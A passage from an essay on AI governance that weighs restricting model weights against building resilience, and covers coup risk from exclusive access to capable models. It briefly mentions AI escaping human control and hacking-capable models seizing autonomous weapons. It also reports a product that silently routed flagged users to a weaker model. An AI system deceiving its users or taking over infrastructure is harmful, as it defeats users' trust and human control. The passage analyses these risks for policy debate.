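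They also explain why governments neglect resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which Washington is bad at. Restricting one company needs only an order from the executive branch, and it feels fair because the company created the risk. But a country that relies on restrictions alone is exposed if one technical breakthrough makes dangerous models cheap to train.

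Supporters of limits can reply that resilience takes time to build, and that limits provide that time. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that because Chinese companies tend to release their weights, an American lead lets the United States guard against every potential bad actor, not just the Chinese government. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and Toner favours targeted delays for this purpose. The two camps are therefore closer than they sound, and differ mainly over what to do when the time runs out. People who want adaptation have the better answer, because supporters of limits don't offer one.

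Their answer may still fail. Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new dangers arrive within a few years, and doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, a problem nobody has experience with. Scott Alexander is a little more hopeful in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. If companies learn to make closed models safe while open ones remain dangerous, Alexander writes, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. This depends on companies first solving the hardest problem, which is how to make closed models safe.

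### Too few hands

The fifth premise compares the dangers of spreading a model with those of concentrating it. The most extreme danger of concentration is a coup. The research organisation Forethought treats exclusive access to very capable AI as one of three main risk factors for coups, and *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* applies Forethought's work to models that are good at hacking. If armies came to depend on fully autonomous weapons, someone with a sufficiently strong model could disable some of them and take over others. No army depends on such weapons yet, so this danger is more a reason for care over the next several years than an objection to guarding today's weights.

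Companies have already misused their position in smaller ways. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests flagged by its safety filters to a weaker model. It told users about the switch, except when the filter suspected distillation. Researchers called the unannounced switch an attempt to hamper open-source work and mislead users, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic quickly corrected the problem, apologising and making the switch visible on 11 June, but customers without the weights had no way to rule out something similar happening again.

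The next day, the government ordered restrictions on Fable and Mythos. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers can lose their main products with little warning. Lawfare adds that when the standards are unknown, approval may depend at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

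Kapoor and Narayanan offer three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs an unusually good justification. It restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The June order had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect such measures to escalate, because a government serious about stopping the spread of dangerous abilities would soon have to restrict open-weight models, and then ordinary paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of these measures to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

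That demand is fair, but the history they cite is less discouraging than their conclusion. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Encryption controls ended up similarly narrow, but only after years of lawsuits.

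Copies can be limited without limiting use, because people can still have inference-only access. Publishing the weights spreads power unevenly, since a large company or a state can afford to run thousands of copies and would gain far more than a citizen who rents one server. Open weights protect people from losing access, but they do little against a company that uses its best model in secret. Lawfare makes a similar complaint about government reviews that cover only public releases. Outside inspectors with access to the company's internal systems would be a better remedy for secret use than more copies.

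Supporters could also define "a few" as several competing companies, none of which could use an ability that the others lacked. But this makes the second premise harder to satisfy, because each extra holder gives thieves another target. A government that wants to guard against both theft and monopoly has to accept some risk of each, and it can safely allow more holders only if each one gets much better at security.
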